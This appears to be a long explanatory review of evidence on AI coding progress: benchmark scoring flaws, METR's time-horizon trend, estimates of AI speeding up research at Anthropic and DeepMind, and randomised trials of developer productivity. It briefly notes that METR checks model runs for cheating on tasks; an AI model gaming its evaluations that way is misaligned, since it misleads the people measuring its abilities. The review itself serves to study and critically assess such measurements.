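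Many of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than code from Anthropic's recent models.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a good change for only one problem. OpenAI's audit suggests that the assumption is less safe for the hardest problems, where the tests reject more correct solutions. If so, METR's acceptance rates are slightly too low.

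METR had tried a smaller version of this in August 2025. In its *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. But 11 of the 15 had failed the tests, so only four of the rejected changes had passed. Even if half of an agent's passing code were good enough to merge, four such changes would all be rejected about 6% of the time.

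The researchers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, whereas the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks. A change that nobody would merge as it stood could therefore still have saved time. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines compared with 17, so we can't tell from these two studies whether AI improved between them.

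### How sceptics overread the study

The 2026 study is good evidence against reading a benchmark score as the share of real problems AI can solve. Some people drew much stronger conclusions. LeadDev, a website for software managers, reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the AI changes that passed the tests. That is roughly what the unadjusted figures show, but on the same measure the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human changes their own projects had accepted.

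The agents were also at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR said it was not claiming a basic limit on what the agents could do, and that better instructions might solve many of the problems. Other conditions favoured the agents, because METR removed stray files they had left behind and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

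The five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025. The Decoder noted in its report on the study that much of the recent excitement about AI coding concerned newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR hadn't tested. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that AI was improving so quickly that even a large gap could soon close, but the study can't confirm that forecast.

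Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from the same five models that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". The blogger left out each model in turn and predicted its acceptance rate from the other four. The errors were smaller with a flat line than with METR's rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129).

With only five models, a flat line can easily do best in this comparison even when models are improving, because four points are too few to estimate a slope well. The flat line also did better than a line with a single jump in late 2024 (0.0117), so the same reasoning would also rule out the jump that the blogger thought had probably happened. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, which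 had not been the leading model on its release. The blogger acknowledged that newer models might be better and that nobody had measured them as carefully.

### Better scoring and independent reviews

In June 2026 Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark that tries to measure what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers helped to create, with about 40 hours of work on each. A solution fails if it has any fault serious enough that a maintainer would block it. Cognition reported that its scoring wrongly accepted 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro's, and that even the best models of the time struggled. Their difficulty is some evidence that the gap METR found had not disappeared with newer models, though Cognition chose the tasks and sells a competing product, the coding agent Devin.

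Even with a stricter scorer, other choices still affect the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the published scores come from several harnesses and that each model is shown at the reasoning effort that gave its best result. But each score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't depend on a single lucky one.

Epoch has also begun to review benchmarks themselves. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that it had rated one as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how many are flawed in general. Anyone who quotes a score from one of the four unjudged benchmarks is relying on its makers' word, though the benchmark may still be sound.

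### What a score can and cannot be cited for

A benchmark score is a success rate on one set of tasks, with one way of running the model and one definition of success. The 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified meant that a model passed the hidden tests on roughly 400 of 500 mostly small Python problems, some of which it may have seen before. That score does not show that AI could do 81% of a programmer's work, or even that maintainers would have accepted 81% of the model's changes.

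Scores are better evidence for comparing models if the models all ran on the same version of the test with the same harness. The lead also has to be larger than luck would explain. On 500 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a one-point lead is no reason to prefer either model. A large lead is stronger evidence, provided the winner wasn't exposed to more of the answers.

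A sceptic can cite a low score as evidence of weakness only if the tests accept correct answers and the harness lets the model work properly. METR's study supports the claim that, for agents from 2024 and 2025, SWE-bench Verified scores were roughly twice the rate at which maintainers would have merged the agents' first attempts. A claim about agents from late 2026 would need a new review of their code, preferably one that lets the agents respond to the maintainers' comments.

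## Judging a claim about the pace of progress

A single benchmark score can't support a claim about pace, which needs measurements from several dates on the same scale. Most benchmarks make a poor scale because models soon score close to 100% on them. METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph* describes how people repost the chart of these horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

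### From timed people to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. The set behind its chart up to May 2026 had 228 tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
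2. The model attempts each task six times, and staff check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR found a horizon of roughly 12 hours and a β of roughly 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. With those values, the model would succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

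The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in that rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. If the model's real success rate on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, its horizon would be 8.6 hours instead of 12.

The hours measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

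### The November 2026 figures

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

METR needed new, harder tasks to get these results. Since May it had warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on the old set of tasks, which had too few long ones. The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

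METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

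### How much the choice of window matters

The paper that introduced the method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. Someone who wants to predict the future has to decide whether the long-run pace or the recent one will continue. The formula is simple:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

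Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the two doubling times give very different answers.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| Horizon in November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |
| Date of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Date of a one-year horizon (2,000 working hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

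After two years, the faster trend gives a horizon more than nine times as long as the slower one does. Both forecasts are extrapolations, because METR's old set had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue on tasks that take a person months.

The doubling time can be measured over more than two periods. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he took these figures as evidence that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not as fast as some people had expected. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but the paper that introduced the chart gave seven. Later versions of the chart showed about four.

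Picking two data points can produce almost any pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months means about one doubling every eight months, which a sceptic could present as a slowdown. If the model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was less than four months, and if it was 66 hours, the horizon has fallen. The 12-hour and 27-hour estimates also come from different sets of tasks, so nobody should compare them this way.

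A trend measured over a long period averages over changes in how companies build models, but a short period includes few models, so its trend is noisy. A claim that the trend has changed is more convincing if it gives a cause and a second measure shows the change at about the same time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

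### Why the trend is more reliable than the hours

METR treats the time each task takes a person as exact, but its staff know it isn't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times from people and relied on an expert's estimate. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed, although a failure after ten hours suggests the task takes longer than that.

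On 29 November 2026 a blogger called ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Every horizon could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual people differ from one another. For the November figure, that would mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

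The trend still holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. If the true horizons were one hour and then two hours, and METR reported 2.3 hours and 4.6 hours, it would still find one doubling. An error of that size does shift the date at which a forecast reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the shift is about four months at the recent pace. By comparison, changing the doubling time in the table above moved the date of a one-year horizon by 21 months.

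An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating the newest models and the speed of progress. There may also be an error in the other direction. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry argued that the lengths assigned to most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. He thought that correcting this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

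Barry also showed how easily one model's estimated time horizon can change. When he counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. When he left out the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and Barry suspected that the drop mostly reflected how few tasks there were.

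Even when a model's time horizon is measured accurately, the same proportional increase can take different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a fairly small improvement, while one from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. But when they estimated each model's general ability directly, the results followed METR's published trend almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track general ability better than it tracks the length of the tasks AI can do.

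The past trend doesn't determine the future one either. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

Some popular uses of the chart survive these criticisms better than others.

| Use of the chart | Does it survive? |
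|---|---|
| "AI's ability at software tasks has grown exponentially since 2019." | Yes. The reanalyses changed the horizons much more than the trend. |
| "Progress has been faster since 2024." | Probably. Epoch's index also sped up, but the size of the change depends on the window. |
| "This model is better, because its horizon is 20% longer." | No. The uncertainty in each figure is much larger than 20%. |
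| "AI can now work by itself for 27 hours." | No. The 27 hours is human time, and the model fails half the time. |
| "AI can do any office task that takes a person 27 hours." | No. METR tested mostly self-contained software tasks. |
| "AI will be doing month-long projects by next autumn." | Only as one end of a range, and only for similar tasks. |

Thomas Kwa, one of the original authors, made several of these points in a note for METR (2026). He wrote that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes in screen-based work. He added that some jobs are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He still stood by the long-run trend and considered it the most important result.

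### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Time horizons show how fast models are improving, but not why. Enthusiasts who expect recursive self-improvement argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. The best outside evidence comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

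METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that October. The 95% interval for this analysis was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of doing it gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

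This comparison also depends on the baseline period. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, just before the pace of progress nearly doubled, according to Epoch. Anthropic's recent rate would therefore look even more unusual compared with the rate in 2022 or 2023. Using only the last few months before October 2025 as the baseline might give another figure.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate, 1.3 times on the estimate with other companies' models, and 1.08 times on the lowest estimate.

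People often confused these two findings. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is close to what METR concluded. Newsroom America described the study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which attributes all of the acceleration to AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also relied on an estimated speed-up of about a factor of two and left out the range. He argued that it ruled out the strongest version of a common sceptical argument, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop additional research labour from making much difference. His argument is reasonable if the figure is right, but a speed-up of 1.1 or even 1.4 would be much weaker evidence. Davidson still thought that the shortage could slow progress later, and that the evidence for an accelerating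 feedback loop was not overwhelming.

### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind seemed to give the opposite answer in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

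The following month The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true if AI contributed a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The laboratory's work may also have changed between the two statements, although a few weeks is a short time for that.

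The October report is better evidence about the pace, because it refers to an index that the company tracked over time, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about the causes of success. Readers outside the company can't check either account. A steady index at DeepMind also doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, since the companies use different indexes and one company may have sped up while the other did not.

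### What companies choose to disclose

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

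Choosing which indicator to report creates a selection effect even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a laboratory tracks ten independent indicators of its research pace. Its true pace is 1.4 times the old one, and each indicator has a standard error of 0.3. The highest of the ten will average about 1.9 and the lowest about 0.9. The laboratory could truthfully publish a figure showing that its pace had nearly doubled, or one showing no speed-up at all.

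Readers can't correct for this by assuming that companies always exaggerate. A laboratory has reason to look fast to investors, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public. But a laboratory also has reason to look slow to regulators, or when a faster pace would trigger its own safety commitments. The redactions could have hidden evidence in either direction, because details of a successful research method would help rivals, and an analysis of what was holding Anthropic back might help them too. Anthropic did redact METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

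Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how two accurate descriptions of the same number can leave very different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording.

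The difference mattered because the company had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

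Companies sometimes publish a striking number along with a warning about it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic announced that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) still inferred from the same figure, assuming that the new code was as good as the old, that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.

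Outsiders also can't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos had brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration became clear only when METR added internal models. A pace measured from public releases may therefore reflect a company's decisions about when to release models as well as its progress in building them.

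METR's judgement is more valuable than a company's statement about itself because METR's staff saw the hidden evidence and were allowed to say when a finding depended on it. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of data that it considered ambiguous, and no second team has examined that data.

### Half of the record

An enthusiast and a sceptic can each make a strong case from this record without saying anything false. The enthusiast can quote METR's "about twice as fast", the 3.6-month doubling time and Kavukcuoglu's interview. The sceptic can cite DeepMind's October report, the estimate of 1.4, the redactions and the models' poor results on tasks that need judgement.

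Lorica's summary of the assessment is fair even though it takes only a few paragraphs. It includes the range of 1.1 to 2.9, the estimate of 1.4, the redactions and the doubt about whether the findings apply to less clearly defined work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, which is defensible because even METR's lowest estimate was above one. A sceptic can reasonably reply that 1.1 is too close to one to show any change, and that "twice as fast" at one company, on one kind of task, does not establish that AI research in general is speeding up.

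## Judging a claim that AI makes people faster

METR objected to an earlier Anthropic risk report partly because the company had relied on a survey of its own staff. Much of the public argument about AI at work also relies on self-reports. For example, a programmer writes that a week's work now takes a day, and enthusiasts repeat it. Such claims are about uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. The programmer knows how long the job took with AI but can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

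### A coin toss for each task

METR tried to replace that guess with a measurement in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new work.

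Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, most people used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose another tool or not use AI at all.

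Earlier studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts without getting any more work done, for example by writing wordier code. This trial avoided that problem by fixing the list of tasks before the toss. Its programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they were allowed to use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

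The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The researchers used the programmers' own forecasts to correct for this, and the correction made AI look better.

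Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but AI slowed those people about as much as the others, and programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. With so few people, though, comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive.

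The programmers could always choose not to use the AI, so being allowed to use it should not have slowed down anyone who judged correctly when it would help. Some may have knowingly given up speed to make the work easier, since a few said using AI took less effort. Otherwise, the programmers were slower because they kept using AI in the mistaken belief that it saved them time.

### What this does to testimonials

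These programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, where 1 is perfect, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They also each spent about 30 hours on the trial, working partly with AI and partly without, which gave them a better basis for comparison than most people have. But nobody did the same task both ways, so nobody saw the difference directly.

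A testimonial about a modest gain is therefore weak evidence of any gain. If people tend to report saving a fifth of their time whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, the likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1. Hundreds of similar reports don't help if they all share the same error, as the agreement among the experts illustrates.

The trial matters less for testimonials that don't depend on estimating time saved. Someone who had never programmed before and now has a working app can tell that AI made a difference without timing the work. Their experience supports the claim that AI can help in some cases, but it doesn't show how much time AI saves a professional.

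### How "these developers" became "programmers"

The summary "AI slows programmers" leaves out nearly all the conditions that limited the result. The programmers were experienced and used early-2025 tools on large projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues found signs that familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown. They warned that the result did not show that AI was generally unhelpful to programmers, and said it was consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

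METR had expected the misreading, and in August 2025 it published an essay on how it had chosen its words. The researchers considered titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" instead of "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for the overestimate was stronger. The low end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is close to no effect, but it is still 22 percentage points away from the 20% saving the programmers believed in. The researchers also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold in other settings.

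They nevertheless kept the slowdown in the title. Many of METR's staff believed that AI was advancing quickly, and the essay acknowledges that they might be wrong. If they were, playing down the slowdown would have misled people towards the staff's own views. They expected many readers to see only the chart, so they tried to prevent the opposite misreading by adding details to the title and subtitle, such as the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

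The essay also describes how readers overgeneralised an earlier METR result in the opposite direction. Many people took its finding about time horizons to apply to all tasks, not just software tasks. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had explained the limit more clearly in places such as the blog post.

The 19% figure is now out of date. The finding about beliefs may have lasted better, because it concerns people's judgement, but it also comes from only 16 people.

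### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. It involved 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and explained why it didn't trust them.

For the returning programmers, the estimated change in task time was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new programmers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, so neither result by itself shows that AI saved time. The results also don't show that AI helped the returning group more, because chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

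The change since the first trial is better supported. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a change as large as the one from +19% to −18% would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the ten people who came back may have differed from the six who didn't, and they worked on different tasks for lower pay, so better AI isn't the only possible explanation.

Some readers missed this reversal. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". METR's wording may have contributed to the mistake. It wrote of "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time. Read literally, a negative speed-up is a slowdown, and an 18% slowdown would be almost the same as the original estimate of 19%.

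A summary can also leave out uncertainty that the full account states. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw figures. The full account concludes, drawing on conversations with the programmers, that AI was probably helping them more than it had a year earlier, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

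### The tasks that nobody submitted

The second trial ran into difficulty because programmers had come to like AI. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some programmers refused to take part. Others joined but kept certain tasks out of the trial in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 on their own.

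An invented example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a group of programmers has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40:

true saving = (60 × 10% + 40 × 70%) ÷ 100 = 34%

The programmers now withhold half of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial measures the remaining 80:

measured saving = (60 × 10% + 20 × 70%) ÷ 80 = 25%

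Random assignment can't fix this. The coin toss makes the comparison fair only for the 80 tasks in the trial, not for the 20 that never entered it. If the programmers withheld all 40, the trial would correctly measure a 10% saving on the rest, but a reader who took that as the average for all their work would underestimate the saving by 24 percentage points. The same thing happens when people refuse to take part, if those who refuse would have benefited most.

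In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers in the real trial said they were withholding some tasks. Because this is a share of people, it doesn't measure how much work was missing. METR thought the problem affected a minority of both programmers and tasks, which would limit the bias.

The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made the problem worse. Someone who refuses to work without AI for $50 an hour might have agreed for $150, so the refusals don't measure only enthusiasm for AI.

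Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the long ones, the average time for tasks done without AI comes out too low, which makes AI look less useful. Agents also made time hard to record. Suppose a programmer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated while the agent runs for 45 minutes. The task may be recorded as taking 15 minutes or an hour.

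### How large could the missing saving be?

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved. That depends on whether programmers withheld the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. They chose which tasks to withhold by how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial their expectations had been badly wrong on average. If their choices were unrelated to the real savings, withholding tasks would not bias the result.

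A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that programmers' expectations did partly predict how much time AI saved. TFD estimated a saving of 6% across the whole trial, 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This modestly supports METR's view, but TFD didn't calculate margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

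TFD then tried to allow for the missing work, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. It assumed that half the tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, including the programmer with the highest estimated saving, 25%. The result was an overall saving of about 20%.

TFD didn't present this as a best guess, and it isn't an upper limit. The programmer who avoided the 20-hour tasks was describing a saving of 90%, far more than anything TFD estimated from the submitted tasks. If that description was accurate and such tasks were common, the true average saving could be much higher. The trial can't show whether it was, because it has no measurements of those tasks.

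### Asking people again

If programmers won't work without AI, researchers can go back to asking them how much it helps. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast.

Speed multiples and percentages of time saved are easy to confuse, so it helps to convert them:

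speed multiple = 1 ÷ (1 + change in task time)

A change of −50% gives 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice the speed. The table puts the main figures on both scales.

| Figure | Change in task time | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, forecast by the programmers | −24% | 1.32 |
| First trial, belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| First trial, measured | +19% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning programmers, measured | −18% | 1.22 |
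| Second trial, new programmers, measured | −4% | 1.04 |
| Survey in early 2026, self-reported | −67% | 3 |

The last row stands out, but it covers different people, somewhat newer tools and a different set of tasks. People with AI take on jobs they would never have done by hand, which can inflate an honest estimate of speed.

Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week and spends four of those hours using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 40 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. The week's output would have taken 76 hours without AI, which gives a speed multiple of 1.9. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the chart and spent the four hours on ordinary work. If the chart is worth no more than that work, AI hasn't increased the value of the week's output.

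METR therefore also asked about the value of people's work, in three ways. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI. On one version of the question, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. An enthusiast could quote the 3 and a sceptic the 1.4 from the same survey.

The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with something striking to report may have been the most willing to. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned caution from the first trial or overcorrected because of it.

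Respondents seemed to mean what they said, since the median one would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employees don't receive most of the value that AI adds for their employer. People may also pay for a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

Companies' staff surveys have the same weaknesses and are often smaller. Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among its "power users" of Claude Opus 4.5. In a November 2025 post quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. Fewer than 20 people had answered, and power users are the people who have found the most use for the product. A few very high answers can also pull up a mean: if five people answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, the median is 2 but the mean is 3.1.

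The first trial justifies distrust of self-reports, but it doesn't show how much to correct these surveys. The programmers in it were wrong by about 40 percentage points. A sceptic who subtracted that from the 67% saving in the table would get 27%, or a speed multiple of about 1.4, but there is no reason to expect the error to be the same size for different workers using different tools. METR knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measured times for the same people.

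### One task, two models

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids both the withheld tasks and the need to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (gives an existing model further training). The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active work.

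People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. There was only one task, so nobody could leave out one that suited AI. Nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken with the other model, either. Counting only active human time also reduces confusion over what to record while an agent runs.

The 1.8 compares one model with another, and doesn't show how much faster either makes people than no AI at all. That depends on a number the pilot didn't measure:

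speed with Fable 5 compared with no AI = 1.8 × speed with Opus 4.6 compared with no AI

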